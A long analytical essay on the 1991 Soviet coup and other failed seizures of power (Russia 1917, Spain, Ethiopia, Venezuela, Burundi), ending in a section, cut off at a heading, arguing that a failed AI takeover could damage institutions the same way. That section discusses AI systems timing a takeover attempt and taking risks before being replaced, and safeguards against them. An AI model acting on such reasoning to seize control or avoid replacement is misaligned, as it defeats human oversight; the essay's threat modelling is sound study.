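Soviet farms didn't grow enough grain for the cities, so the government bought it abroad and had to pay in dollars or other hard currency. About 80% of that currency came from oil, according to *Lessons of the Fall*, a 2022 review essay in American Affairs. The Centre for European Reform's *The Moscow coup(s) of 1991* (2021) puts the oil price at $70 a barrel when Gorbachev took power and $26 a year later. The government borrowed to fill the gap until the banks stopped lending. In 1989 it tried to get one large loan from a group of 300 banks, but only five would take part, and the loan would have been a twentieth of what the country needed.

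That left Western governments as a source of money, and they could attach political conditions. Gorbachev hoped for as much as $75 billion. According to American Affairs, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Saudi Arabia gave one or two billion each, and he was turned down at a conference in London in July 1991, a month before the coup.

Gaidar concluded that holding the Union together would take massive force, and that a government that used it would get no Western money. The Emergency Committee could therefore have won in Moscow and still failed. If it had found a division willing to crush the crowd at the White House, Gaidar wrote, "would the grain appear?" The economist Thayer Watkins, drawing on Gaidar's book *Collapse of an Empire*, likewise says that a successful coup would soon have failed for lack of credit. He also quotes Gaidar's view that after the August days the empire's death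 "was no longer inevitable--it had taken place". So Gaidar thought the coup completed a collapse that was already under way. In remarks published by Taylor & Francis, he said that "after August 1991 the state was non-existent", since the republics ignored Soviet laws and fifteen central banks were operating at once.

Gaidar had a stake in this account. He freed Russia's prices in January 1992, and many Russians blamed him for the hardship that followed. If the economy and the state had both collapsed before he took office, he could not have caused their collapse. The shortage of money was real, but a bankrupt country doesn't necessarily break up. Russia defaulted on its debts in 1998 and lost no territory.

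### Gorbachev's choices

The historian Vladislav Zubok agrees that the finances mattered but denies that the collapse was inevitable. In *Collapse* (2021), he blames Gorbachev's reforms, which he argues deprived the government of resources and strengthened separatists.

His leading example is the enterprise law of 1987. As American Affairs explains, it allowed managers of state enterprises to set up their own banks, borrow from them and form joint companies with foreign partners. Managers could sell state goods to themselves or their partners at the low official price, then resell them at the market price, and they had no reason to reinvest the profit. Gorbachev had also cut deeply into alcohol sales, which brought in much of the state's revenue. Meanwhile he was dismantling the apparatus of the Party, which had 15 million members and which Zubok considers the most important tool the centre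 still had.

Zubok thinks the final blow came from Russia. In an interview with Andrew Jack for Pushkin House, a Russian cultural centre in London, he called the collapse "a split of the Russian elites" and not a classic national rebellion. Yeltsin wanted to be rid of Gorbachev, and because Gorbachev's office belonged to the Union, removing him meant ending the Union too. Zubok said the Soviet Union could have been saved, since its Communist leaders could have introduced markets, as China's did, without introducing elections and free speech.

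Beissinger reviewed the book in an autumn 2023 forum in *Kritika*, a journal of Russian history. He admired the research and agreed that historians should rethink the idea that the collapse was inevitable, but he thought Zubok had put too much weight on two men and on the economy. He argued that none of the economic plans of 1990 could have gone ahead until somebody settled whether the centre or the republics had the right to carry them out. The plans would also have required freeing prices and ending subsidies, which would have caused inflation and unemployment. He also rejected the comparison with China, because four-fifths of China's people lived in the countryside, its early reforms began with family farming, and foreign investors came looking for cheap labour.

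He then cited a study of financial crises in 69 countries by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. Between 1900 and 2011, 46% of the countries had at least one sovereign debt crisis, 72% had a domestic debt crisis and 94% had runaway inflation. Beissinger reckoned that fewer than 7% of these cases led to a coup attempt or mass revolt, let alone to the country breaking up along national lines.

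These figures show that a financial crisis is rarely enough to break up a country, but it could still have played a large part in the case where a country did break up. Suppose a crisis raises the chance of a break-up from 0.1% to 5%. Then 95% of crises would still pass without a break-up, but only one in 50 countries that broke up during a crisis would have done so without it. Nationalist movements usually fail to break up their countries too, so the same argument against the role of the crisis could be used against Beissinger's explanation.

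His argument is stronger when he asks why the Soviet Union broke up along national lines. A government that runs out of money may default or fall, but a country splits along the borders of its republics only if the republics have leaders and voters prepared to secede. The reforms Zubok describes can explain why the republics had power by 1991, but not why so many people wanted to use it to leave.

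Beissinger also complained that Zubok had written the history of a revolution almost entirely from the conversations of people in power. Zubok has explained why he was selective, though in answer to a different question. Charlotte Cowell asked him in *The Collapse of the USSR* why he hadn't written more about the KGB's darker side, and he said he had kept to events with a direct impact on the collapse. But Beissinger thinks the crowds did have a direct impact. He says mass protest in Ukraine in 1990 moved control of the republic from officials who looked to Moscow to officials who wanted sovereignty. Zubok is more cautious in the book than he was with Jack. Engelsberg Ideas' *A ship without a captain* quotes his statement that the book is "not an exercise in 'how the evil empire could have been preserved'".

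The two men agree on more than their exchange suggests. Both treat the Russian declaration of sovereignty as a turning point, and each explains half of it. Yeltsin needed followers to use Russia against the centre, and he would have had none in 1987. Russian voters needed a politician to give them a way to weaken the centre. The two men disagree about whether better decisions in 1990 or 1991 could still have saved a union of some kind. One way to test this is to imagine August 1991 with one thing changed at a time.

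### If the republics had signed on 20 August

Without a coup, Yeltsin, Nazarbayev and Karimov would have signed the treaty in Moscow, and five more republics would have followed over the next few weeks. That union would have lasted only if Russia had ratified the treaty and kept to it, Ukraine had joined in the autumn, and the republics had paid the taxes they agreed to.

If each of these had an even chance and none affected the others, the union would have had one chance in eight. The links between them raise that chance a little, because Russia would have been more likely to stay and to pay if Ukraine had joined. But if Ukraine had refused, the other two would probably have failed too.

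The evidence on Ukraine is mixed. Its parliament had put off the treaty and its voters had attached a condition to membership, but communists still held most of the seats, and it was the coup that made them fear the troops on their soil. According to Sebestyen, Kryuchkov told his fellow plotters that Ukraine would follow the Baltic republics out. *Переломный 1991-й* ("The Turning Point of 1991", 2026), an anniversary feature in the Russian business newspaper *Vedomosti*, argues that the security chiefs were right to expect the treaty to end in the state's collapse, and describes it as ironic that their own coup became the point of no return.

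Beissinger objects that every republic had rejected a federation, and that no confederation, a union in which the member states keep the final say, has ever been stable. This objection fits the treaty Gorbachev offered in November. It fits the August text less well, because that text provided for an elected president, federal taxes and a single army, and eight republics had agreed to it, though some may not have meant to honour it. Zubok preferred a voluntary union like the European Union, which has lasted for decades without that kind of army or president, though its members were not trying to escape from it when they joined.

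Without the coup, a union of eight republics would probably have existed on New Year's Day 1992. Its survival for another five years would have depended mostly on Ukraine, and seems unlikely.

### If the coup had succeeded

The Emergency Committee needed to arrest Yeltsin, and if supporters surrounded him, it needed troops who would fire on them. It then had to make the republics obey and find money to feed the cities.

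The plotters could have taken Moscow. American Affairs notes that of the 500 agents Kryuchkov ordered into action against Gorbachev, only five disobeyed. But surrounding Gorbachev's villa was much easier than storming the parliament, and the army's commanders were already preparing to refuse to storm it. Zubok believes the result might have been different if the plotters had stopped foreign journalists from reporting and had taken Yeltsin's government as seriously as they did Gorbachev's. Outside Moscow, most local governments in Russia had not declared for Yeltsin and would probably have accepted whoever won.

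The republics were a bigger problem. Beissinger describes the Soviet elite of 1991 as cautious bureaucrats unwilling to use violence on Stalin's scale, and the army as angry at having to do police work. But his account suggests that less violence could sometimes hold a republic, since one bloody crackdown kept Azerbaijan in the Union for another year and a half. The Committee would have had to repeat that crackdown in at least six republics at once, and perhaps in Ukraine, with soldiers who had just hesitated in front of a few barricades.

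Gaidar's question about grain then matters. A military government might have stopped paying foreign debts, cut the defence budget or rationed food, and other poor dictatorships have survived for years that way. But the plotters had promised to restore order and end the shortages, and had no plan for doing so. Their victory would most likely have delayed the break-up by months or a few years and made it bloodier.

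The collapse could have been delayed longer only if Zubok is right that the centre's instruments of power still worked. The coup is the best evidence on this, and it showed that they worked for three days, as long as nobody had to shoot.

### If the Party and the KGB had stayed out

Dunlop's explanation depends on who took part, so we can test it by imagining the coup without the participants he thinks mattered most. In that case, Yazov and Pavlov would have acted with only the army and the cabinet, the KGB would have protected Gorbachev, and the Party would have condemned the plot the same morning. This is somewhat hard to imagine, because Kryuchkov organised the real coup and his KGB officers cut the telephone lines.

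Gorbachev would then have returned to a loyal secret police and a Party that had not been discredited by a coup. This could have saved the Union only if both had been willing and able to act for him against Yeltsin and Ukraine.

The KGB probably could have made a difference in Moscow. It was still strong after the coup. According to American Affairs, the winners put it under Russian control without dismantling it, and the Centre for European Reform says Vladimir Putin later reassembled most of it into the Federal Security Service. It passed to Russia because its part in the coup had disgraced it. Had it stayed out of the coup, it would have remained with Gorbachev, and Yeltsin would have had no excuse for claiming its communications lines or archives.

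The Party had been losing power since 1988, and the Komsomol did not survive even though it had condemned the coup. If the Party had played no part in the coup, it would have kept its buildings and newspapers for longer, but it had already lost its hold over the republics' governments.

Yeltsin would still have been the leader who stood on a tank to oppose the coup, and he would still have had the popular mandate that Gorbachev lacked. The Centre for European Reform calls his seizure of the Union's powers a second coup and "the one which counted", and notes that Muscovites did not come out to protest when he stripped Gorbachev of authority.

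The change would have mattered least in Kyiv. Kravchuk and his deputies were afraid because somebody in Moscow had seized control of an army with troops in Ukraine, and they would have been just as afraid of Yazov without Kryuchkov. Dunlop's mechanism therefore explains Gorbachev's helplessness in Moscow much better than it explains Ukraine's vote. With the KGB behind him, Gorbachev might have remained president of the union into 1992, but Ukraine would still have been leaving it.

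### Cause, speed and form

The newest full account, Robert Service's *The August Coup* (2026), treats the coup attempt as the key moment in the Soviet Union's fall. Sebestyen, who calls the book the most definitive of the many on the subject, writes that the plotters "brought forward all they feared most", and its publisher, Pan Macmillan, says that their failure "hastened the fall of the USSR". Both describe the coup as speeding up the collapse. The coup could have been the key moment in a collapse that was already likely, so Service's emphasis on August doesn't contradict Beissinger's focus on the years before it.

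The evidence best supports the claim that the coup hastened the collapse. The six republics were leaving with or without a coup. Ukraine might have left anyway, but its parliament is very unlikely to have declared independence on 24 August without the coup. The coup also ended whatever chance the treaty had of keeping eight or nine republics in a union. If that chance was good, the coup caused the collapse rather than only hastening it. The counterfactuals suggest that the chance was poor but not zero, so Beissinger's "by early 1991" seems too confident.

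Polls from December 1991 found strong public support both for the Belovezha agreement and for keeping a union, so they don't help much in deciding whether the failed coup caused the collapse.

The coup clearly shaped the form of the collapse, though not the borders along which the country split. It let Russia take over the centre's institutions almost whole, and it changed who was in office when the Belovezha agreement was signed. Nasha Niva (2026), a Belarusian news outlet, reports that a parliamentary commission in Belarus proposed dismissing several officials who had supported the Emergency Committee. All of them kept their jobs except the chairman of parliament, Dzemyantsei, who was forced out before the commission began work. He later wrote in his memoirs that he would never have signed the agreement. His successor, Shushkevich, signed it gladly. Without the coup, Yeltsin and Kravchuk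 would have needed a different host in December, and perhaps a different way to end the Union.

### How Russians judge the coup in 2026

The thirty-fifth anniversary brought a good deal of coverage in Russia, and outlets close to the state mostly described August 1991 as a loss. *Izvestia*, which the government's digital ministry helps to fund, said in the summary of its article *Последний шанс сохранить СССР* (2026) ("The Last Chance to Save the USSR") that three days in Moscow had sped up the collapse. Two days later, another *Izvestia* article called the coup's failure one of the key events leading to the break-up. REN TV, a sister channel, described the coup as the start of a civil war that had not really ended. *Argumenty i Fakty*, a weekly that Moscow's city government bought in 2014, wrote that many of the people who defended the White House had no idea what they were doing, and that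 the Belovezha agreement came as a sobering shock to them.

Radio Liberty's Russian service, which is blocked in Russia, instead mourned the failure of the democratic revolution. In *Забытая революция. Август 1991-го как упущенный шанс* ("The Forgotten Revolution: August 1991 as a Missed Chance"), Sergei Medvedev asked a political scientist and a historian why it had failed.

Ordinary Russians are less sure than either. The Levada Centre, an independent pollster that the government has labelled a foreign agent, asked who had been right in August 1991 and published the answers in *События августа 1991 года в общественном мнении 35 лет спустя* (2026) ("The Events of August 1991 in Public Opinion 35 Years On"). The answers had barely changed since its 2018 poll, which Meduza covered in *New poll shows narrow majority of Russians think nobody was right* (2018).

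| Who was right in August 1991? | 2018, % | 2026, % |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 53 | 53 |
| The Emergency Committee | 13 | 15 |
| Yeltsin and the democrats | 10 | 7 |

In both years only 6% called the coup's defeat a victory for a democratic revolution. About four in ten now see the coup as a tragedy with ruinous consequences for the country, and nearly as many see it as an episode in a power struggle at the top. Only a minority supports either side. In 2008 more people supported Yeltsin (17%) than the Committee, but since 2018 more have supported the Committee.

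Russians don't agree on what the plotters wanted. In the Levada Centre's 2026 poll, 23% thought the plotters were trying to strengthen their own positions, 22% thought they were trying to prevent the break-up of the Soviet Union (up from 16% in 2001), and 17% thought they had no clear programme.

Many more Russians regret the collapse of the Soviet Union than sympathise with the men who tried to save it by force. In February 2026 the state-owned pollster VCIOM found that 57% of Russians regretted the collapse and more than half thought it could have been avoided, according to the state news agency TASS (*Over half of Russians long for days of USSR*, 2026). Among the oldest respondents, born before 1947, 79% regretted it, against 33% of those born since 2001. In an August 2016 poll reported by Russian Life, 16% of Russians thought life would have been better if the plotters had won, 19% thought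 it would have been worse, and 43% couldn't say.

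## Other failed seizures that broke the order they attacked

In August 1917, the commander of the Russian army sent troops towards the capital to restore order. They stopped without a battle, but the government fell within two months. Seizures of power also failed, wholly or in part, in Spain in 1936, Ethiopia in 1989, Venezuela in 1992 and Burundi in 1993, and the political order in each country later broke down. The three mechanisms of 1991 (exposed weakness, compromised institutions and credit for the rescuer) recur in these cases, though only Russia in 1917 clearly had all three.

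### What Kornilov and Kerensky intended

The February Revolution of 1917 overthrew the tsar and left two authorities in Petrograd, then Russia's capital. The Provisional Government, which grew out of the old parliament, ran the ministries. The Petrograd Soviet, a council of workers' and soldiers' deputies, had the loyalty of the garrison. In its Order Number One, the Soviet gave elected soldiers' committees control of the weapons and told troops to obey the new government only when its orders didn't conflict with the Soviet's. In April (by Russia's calendar, then thirteen days behind the Western one), General Lavr Kornilov, the district commander, ordered protesting regiments back to barracks. They ignored him and went back only when the Soviet told them to, according to the essay *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power*.

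Alexander Kerensky became prime minister in July, as an offensive against the Central Powers was collapsing, and made Kornilov Supreme Commander. Kornilov wanted the death penalty for military crimes behind the lines as well as at the front, and less power for the soldiers' committees. He later proposed martial law on the railways and in defence factories, which would have banned strikes there. Kerensky sympathised, but adopting this programme meant breaking with the Soviet, his original base of support.

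In mid-August the prime minister seemed to decide in Kornilov's favour. He sent his deputy war minister, Boris Savinkov, to army headquarters to settle the terms and ask for the Third Cavalry Corps to come to Petrograd. Both sides expected a demonstration by the Bolsheviks, Lenin's party, and more trouble once the government announced the new measures. So when Kornilov sent the corps towards the capital, he was doing what the prime minister had asked.

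The agreement broke down within days because of Vladimir Lvov, a former minister considered unreliable by nearly everyone who dealt with him. Lvov had talked to Kerensky about changing the government, and then presented himself to Kornilov as Kerensky's envoy. He offered the general three options, including a dictatorship. Kornilov preferred the dictatorship and said he would take the role if offered it, though he wanted Kerensky and Savinkov in the cabinet. On 26 August Lvov reported this to Kerensky as an ultimatum. Kerensky checked by teleprinter, but asked Kornilov only to confirm the message he had sent through Lvov, without saying what it was. Kornilov confirmed it, and Kerensky dismissed him and would not let Savinkov try to clear up the misunderstanding. On 27 August Kornilov refused to step down and told General Alexander Krymov, who was leading the troops, to keep advancing.

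Historians disagree about what lay behind the Kornilov affair. Siobhan Peeling, in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, sets out three views: Kornilov planned a coup, Kerensky manipulated Kornilov, a simple soldier, to strengthen his own position, or the two bungled a joint move towards authoritarian rule. Siegelbaum, in *Kornilov Affair*, calls it an attempted putsch by a man who thought the government too spineless to deserve survival. Kerensky spent much of his later life trying to prove that there had been a plot. In his 1927 history, excerpted by Alpha History, he traced the plot back to before mid-August.

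The political scientist Brian Taylor, in *The Army and the Revolution, 1917*, finds the evidence for a plot weak. The government's own commission of inquiry interviewed the officers, searched their premises and found nothing. Lvov was the only witness who claimed direct knowledge of a conspiracy, and he gave the commission four versions of his story. Kornilov also had not arranged a way to reach Krymov if the government cut the lines, which would be odd if he was planning to attack that government.

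This is convincing for the days before 27 August, though Kornilov could well have moved against the government later if it had rejected his programme. Earlier that month he had told his chief of staff that he might need to put pressure on it. After his dismissal he was in open mutiny, whatever he had planned before. What happened next depended less on his intentions than on what Petrograd's soldiers believed they were.

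### Who stopped the march

At first both Kerensky and Kornilov expected Kornilov to win. The government had few troops it could rely on, but the Soviet had people who would act on its appeals. Railway workers held up the trains carrying Krymov's men. Workers formed armed detachments called Red Guards, and soldiers and sailors occupied strategic positions in the city. Agitators went out to the stranded troops, who learned that there was no Bolshevik rising to put down and that the prime minister had accused their commander of mutiny. Most accounts agree there was almost no fighting. Krymov killed himself.

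The government was in an embarrassing position even after it won. Two generals had refused to replace Kornilov, and the front commanders were telegraphing to ask whom they should obey. The government told the army to keep following Kornilov's operational orders until a successor could reach headquarters, even though it had accused him of treason. Kornilov called this "an episode unique in world history".

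Of the front commanders, only Anton Denikin openly defied the government, and he sent no troops. Taylor points out that the prospect of failure can't have done much to deter the others, since both sides at first expected Kornilov to succeed. This is hard to reconcile with Singh's theory that officers join the side they expect to win. Taylor thinks the other commanders stayed out mainly because they believed soldiers should keep away from politics, and because the country was at war.

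### How the Bolsheviks gained

Eight weeks earlier the Bolsheviks had looked beaten. In July, regiments under their influence had tried to force the Soviet to take power, and had failed. The government arrested many of the party's organisers in the garrison, closed its soldiers' newspaper and drew up a plan to send 100,000 unreliable troops out of the city. It carried out only part of the plan because commanders at the front didn't want the men. It never brought the arrested Bolsheviks to trial. By late August the party had already recovered much of what it had lost, so the Kornilov affair sped up a revival that was already under way.

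To defend the capital, the government and the Soviet released imprisoned Bolsheviks and let the party's supporters in the factories and the garrison have weapons. The party had warned for months of a counter-revolution from the right, and now seemed to have been right. According to Kowalski's *October Revolution*, it won its first majority in the Petrograd Soviet on 31 August and one in Moscow on 5 September. In the garrison, it set up or enlarged cells in regiments that had helped put down the July rising.

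The moderate socialists who led the Soviet had also opposed Kornilov but got very little credit for it. They had supported the war and the government, and soldiers knew that Kerensky, the prime minister, had been negotiating with Kornilov about restoring the death penalty and the officers' powers. Many soldiers believed that Kerensky and the high command had conspired against them. The Bolsheviks, like Yeltsin in 1991, had visibly resisted the coup, and they had no part in the policies that soldiers blamed for it.

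### Why the Provisional Government fell

The army suffered most. Officers lost their remaining authority, whether or not they had supported Kornilov, and soldiers arrested more of them. One commander on the Northern Front, the part of the line nearest Petrograd, reported "complete distrust towards the high command staff". In Petrograd, according to the essay on the garrison, officers could hardly get soldiers to carry out even routine duties.

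On 9 October the army ordered part of the garrison to prepare to leave for the front. The Germans were advancing along the Baltic, but the government also wanted to get rid of its most unruly troops. Soldiers who had lived through the Kornilov affair in August saw the order as a second plot, and the Bolshevik press encouraged them. The Soviet, now under Bolshevik control, set up a Military Revolutionary Committee, officially to defend the city. By 23 October nearly the whole garrison had agreed to ignore any order that the committee hadn't countersigned. Leon Trotsky, who directed much of this, later judged that the rising was at least three-quarters won by then.

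When the Bolsheviks seized the capital on 24 and 25 October, the government's main defenders were military cadets and a women's battalion. Kerensky fled to the Northern Front to find troops. Its commander, General Vladimir Cheremisov, whom Kornilov had once insisted on removing from another post, had started to send some, then halted them. Two days before the rising, Cheremisov had handed a government commissar an order to have troops ready, saying "This is political and has nothing to do with me." Kerensky eventually marched with about 1,000 Cossacks against at least ten times as many men. The Cossacks came from the Third Cavalry Corps, which Kornilov had sent towards Petrograd in August.

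All three mechanisms of 1991 were therefore at work, but the Provisional Government's existing weakness is a serious rival explanation for its fall. It kept Russia in a war that most soldiers wanted to end, while peasants seized the land and prices soared. It had never controlled the garrison, as Kornilov had found out in April. The government might well have fallen in the winter of 1917 even without him.

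The Kornilov affair better explains how and when the Provisional Government fell. In mid-October the Bolsheviks' own organisers were unsure of their support. At a meeting of the party's Petrograd committee, only eight of nineteen district representatives thought the masses were ready to fight. Most soldiers would come out for the Soviet, but few for the party alone. The Bolsheviks needed a majority in the Soviet and a military order that soldiers would see as a threat, and the memory of Kornilov helped them get both.

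### Spain, July 1936

Spanish officers rose against the elected centre-left government of the Second Republic on 17 and 18 July 1936. They took Seville, Zaragoza and much of the north-west, but failed in Madrid, Barcelona, Valencia and most of the industrial areas. The Republic lost control of events even in the half of the country it kept. Its prime minister resigned rather than arm the trade unions, his successor lasted a few hours, and the next prime minister gave the unions weapons.

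In Barcelona, anarchist militants fought alongside loyal police to defeat the garrison, then emptied its main arsenal. The Catalan president stayed in office, but a militia committee controlled the streets. Across the Republic's territory, unions and local committees took over factories, farms and transport. Armed groups killed tens of thousands of people they suspected of backing the rising, including nearly 7,000 clergy, and for months the government could do little to stop them.

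Two of the mechanisms operated in Spain. The coup had compromised the army and the police, so the government couldn't trust the officers who remained, and the credit for saving the cities went to unions that wanted a revolution. The state's control broke down within days. But such a breakdown needn't be permanent. From September 1936 the government built a new army and gradually recovered its authority. It fell in the spring of 1939 because it lost the civil war to the rebels, who had German and Italian help and the half of the country where the coup had succeeded.

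### Ethiopia, May 1989

Mengistu Haile Mariam, Ethiopia's military ruler, had been fighting rebels in the northern regions of Eritrea and Tigray for more than a decade. On 16 May 1989 he left for a state visit to East Germany, and his senior generals met at the defence ministry to depose him. They told the defence minister to join them or go to jail, and when he refused they shot him. Two loyal officers heard the shots and surrounded the building with tanks. Commanders in Eritrea held out a little longer, but Mengistu was back in control within three days. This account comes from *Regime Stability and Peace Negotiations*, part of the US Library of Congress's Country Studies series.

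Mengistu then purged the army that was fighting his war. At least twelve generals killed themselves or were executed, and the police and loyal troops arrested 300 to 400 officers. They reportedly detained nearly all the generals, division commanders and political commissars serving in the north, and Mengistu replaced them with loyalists, many with little command experience. In an interview cited by the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, a general who had escaped said that 680 officers, including 40 generals, had been removed, arrested or executed. He was urging the United States to shun Mengistu, so his higher figure warrants some caution.

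Observers saw the danger at once. In the Los Angeles Times' *Top Generals Reported Slain in Ethiopia*, a Western diplomat predicted that the army's position in the north would be "substantially eroded", and African Research Bulletin's *Ethiopia* (1989) warned in June of an army without leaders. These forecasts are valuable because they were made without hindsight. Whole units later went over to the rebels with their weapons. Mengistu fled on 21 May 1991, and the rebels entered the capital a week later. Country Studies' *The Demise of the Military Government* names the coup and the loss of Soviet support as perhaps the two crucial causes.

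The historian Fantahun Ayele (2009), in *The Ethiopian Army*, puts the turning point before the coup. He calls the rebels' capture of Afabet, an army base in Eritrea, in March 1988 "the beginning of the end". In February 1989, still before the coup, rebels in Tigray destroyed an army corps. Ayele blames both defeats partly on the way Mengistu controlled his officers. Each commander worked beside a political commissar and a security officer who reported on him separately, and he needed Mengistu's permission to move a brigade. Four weeks before Afabet fell, Mengistu had the general in charge there executed.

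Ayele's evidence makes it hard to treat the coup as the main cause of the defeat. Mengistu had already been purging the army, and the larger purge after the coup hit an army that was losing. Ayele also argues that the plotters had been harming the army before they acted, for example by delaying the training of a commando division, so the conspiracy would have done some damage even if nobody had discovered it.

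The failed coup against Mengistu undermined his regime by compromising its institutions, as the Soviet coup did, but in a different way. Gorbachev's rivals took over his discredited ministries. Mengistu had no rival in the capital, and he damaged the army himself because he could no longer trust it.

### Venezuela, February 1992

On 4 February 1992 Lieutenant Colonel Hugo Chávez and other middle-ranking officers tried to capture Venezuela's president, Carlos Andrés Pérez. Rebel units took several cities, but the attempt in Caracas failed and Chávez surrendered. The government let him speak on live television to tell his comrades elsewhere to lay down their arms. He spoke for about a minute, accepted responsibility and said their goals had not been achieved *por ahora*, "for now". The broadcast ended the coup and made him famous.

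Nobody won lasting credit for defending the government. Rafael Caldera, a former president, said in Congress the same day that people could hardly be expected to defend a democracy that didn't feed them. He won the next presidential election and released Chávez in 1994. Chávez won the presidency in December 1998 with 56% of the vote, and a year later voters approved a new constitution to replace that of 1961.

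Hugo Chávez's failed 1992 coup in Venezuela is the weakest match with 1991. It showed how few people would come out for the government, but it made the attacker popular, the reverse of what happened in Moscow. Nearly seven years also passed between Chávez's defeat and his election. In that time Congress removed President Pérez over a corruption case, a banking crisis wiped out many people's savings, and the price of oil, the country's main export, slumped. Soldiers had already killed hundreds of people during riots over austerity in 1989, three years before the coup made Chávez well known. Even without him, the two parties that had governed since 1958 would probably have lost power to some outsider.

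### Burundi, October 1993

Melchior Ndadaye became Burundi's first freely elected president in July 1993, after winning almost two-thirds of the vote. He was also the first president from the Hutu majority, and officers from the Tutsi minority dominated the army. On 21 October soldiers killed him, along with the president and vice-president of the National Assembly, who were next in line to succeed him. The plotters announced a Committee of Public Salvation and put forward a civilian as head of state. Other governments and many Burundians condemned them, and within a week they handed authority back to the surviving ministers.

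By then Hutu in much of the country were massacring their Tutsi neighbours, and soldiers and Tutsi civilians were killing Hutu in return. A later study by the United Nations Population Fund and the government estimated that about 116,000 people died. The civil war that followed lasted more than a decade. The elected order formally survived until July 1996, when Pierre Buyoya, whom Ndadaye had defeated, took power in a second coup.

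In Burundi the army was the compromised institution, since the only force able to stop the killings was the one that had murdered the president. The case also shows more clearly than the others that an attempted coup can do damage whether or not it fails. Most of the damage came from what the plotters did on the first night, and it's doubtful that their success would have prevented the massacres. The coup's failure explains why Burundi kept a civilian government for another three years, whereas this comparison concerns failures that destroyed the existing order. Burundi also had a long history of mass killing, above all the army's slaughter of Hutu in 1972, and historians still dispute whether Hutu politicians had planned the massacres of 1993.

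### Three conditions

| Failed seizure | Mechanism at work | How long the order lasted | What else could explain its fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, August 1917 | All three | Two months | The war, land seizures, a garrison the government never controlled |
| Spain, July 1936 | Compromised institutions; credit to the rescuer | Days where the coup failed, though the state recovered; the Republic fell in 1939 | The coup's success in the other half, foreign help for the rebels |
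| Ethiopia, May 1989 | Compromised institutions, through a purge | Two years | Earlier defeats, the end of Soviet aid |
| Soviet Union, August 1991 | All three | Four months | Nationalism, lack of money, Gorbachev's reforms |
| Venezuela, February 1992 | Exposed weakness; credit to the attacker | Nearly seven years to Chávez's election | Falling oil income, corruption, a banking crisis |
| Burundi, October 1993 | Compromised institutions | Days for public order; under three years for the elected government | The murders themselves, earlier ethnic massacres |

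In the quickest collapses, the attackers were people the order depended on. Kornilov commanded the army, and Kryuchkov headed the KGB. If a guerrilla band attacks a capital and fails, the government still has its army and may trust it more than before. When the attack comes from the army, the government must either punish people it depends on, as Mengistu did, or keep men it can't trust. Venezuela's government depended less on the plotters. Most of the army stayed loyal, so the government could imprison them without crippling itself.

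In several cases, a rival authority was also ready to take over. Yeltsin's Russia had a president and a parliament, the Petrograd Soviet had the garrison, Barcelona's anarchists had their unions, and Ethiopia's rebels had armies and territory. Venezuela had no rival authority in 1992, and its order lasted several more years. Burundi also had none, and the loss of authority led to massacre and civil war before anyone established a new government. So a rival seems to affect how quickly an order falls and what replaces it more than whether it is damaged.

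Finally, the order was already weak. This condition is the easiest to misuse, because any government that has fallen looks weak in retrospect, so it needs evidence from before the attempt, such as the orders that Petrograd's soldiers ignored in April 1917, the loss of Afabet in 1988 or the Venezuelan riots of 1989. Burundi is a harder case because its president had a strong mandate. He had been in office for three months, and his main weakness was that he didn't control the army.

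Two failed coups that left the order standing provide a rough check. In Spain in February 1981, Civil Guards held parliament at gunpoint and a general sent tanks into Valencia, but King Juan Carlos, the commander-in-chief, appeared on television and ordered the armed forces to uphold the constitution. Spain's young and troubled democracy depended partly on the forces that attacked it, but its head of state got the credit for defeating the coup, and no rival was waiting to take over. In Turkey in July 2016, the plotters again came from inside the armed forces, but President Erdoğan led the resistance and no rival government was ready to replace him. He strengthened his hold on the state by dismissing more than 100,000 public employees, and in 2017 he won a referendum that greatly increased his powers.

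Both countries met the first condition but not the second, which fits the idea that a rival matters. It also helps if the rescuer already holds the highest office, though that didn't save Mengistu, who still faced two rebel armies after defeating his own generals.

### Cases chosen by their outcome

These cases were picked because they ended in a breakdown, so they can show how a failed seizure of power breaks an order but not how often this happens. Suppose that 40 failed seizures meet all three conditions, and that six of the orders they attacked collapse soon afterwards. Someone who studied only those six would find the conditions present every time and might think they nearly guarantee collapse. But the other 34 orders survived, so the risk was 15%.

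A state that can't pay its soldiers or win its war is more likely to face a coup attempt, and more likely to fall even if the attempt does no harm. A failed coup and the collapse that follows it may therefore have the same cause. The evidence that the coup contributed to the collapse is stronger where a particular consequence of its failure did identifiable damage, such as the arming of Petrograd's workers in August 1917 or the arrest of Ethiopia's northern commanders. There is much less evidence of this kind for Burundi and Venezuela.

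To measure the risk, researchers would have to start with a full list of failed coups and judge each government's condition at the time before looking at what happened to it. Political scientists have counted more than 200 failed coups since 1950, and only four of the collapses compared here come from that period.

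## The argument that a failed AI takeover could damage institutions in the same way

In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain lasting control over decisions that people and their institutions would otherwise make, against their will. If people detected and stopped an attempt, they would seem to have won, as Gorbachev did when the coup failed on 21 August 1991. Four months later, the Soviet Union no longer existed. The argument that a failed AI takeover could do similar damage relies on the same three mechanisms as the Soviet collapse. Published authors argue for some of its steps, and the others are inferences from 1991.

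### Why an attempt might fail

An AI system seeking control would have to judge when it was strong enough to win. It couldn't test that judgement without revealing itself, and if it waited, its developer might replace it first. The more systems face this choice, the more likely it is that at least one gets it badly wrong. Suppose each of 100 systems has a 1% chance of acting much too early. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten systems it is about 10%. Independence is a strong assumption, since a thousand copies of one model would probably make the same misjudgement and should count as one system.

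In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) imagines a world whose defenders have already closed off the easiest routes to a takeover, and suggests that AI systems that know they will be replaced "may take significant risks". Kryuchkov was in a similar position in August 1991. He had a secret recording about his own retirement, and a treaty was due to be signed on the 20th.

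Strong defences could also make failure more likely. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, an essay that builds on work at the research organisation RAND, looks for safeguards based on limits that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could not overcome. Some of these limits are mathematical, and others come from the difficulty of moving things in the physical world. Gruetzemacher wants such safeguards to remove every method of attack that is sure to work, leaving only methods that might fail. He also expects strong defences to deter attempts. If he is right on both counts, there would be fewer attempts, and a larger share of them would fail.

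*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to the RAND work, adds that such defences would also protect against a criminal, a state or a company that used an obedient AI to seize power. But none of this guarantees that the first serious attempt will fail. If AI improved very quickly, systems might go from too weak to try to strong enough to win, with little time in between.

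### Overseers who had not been in control

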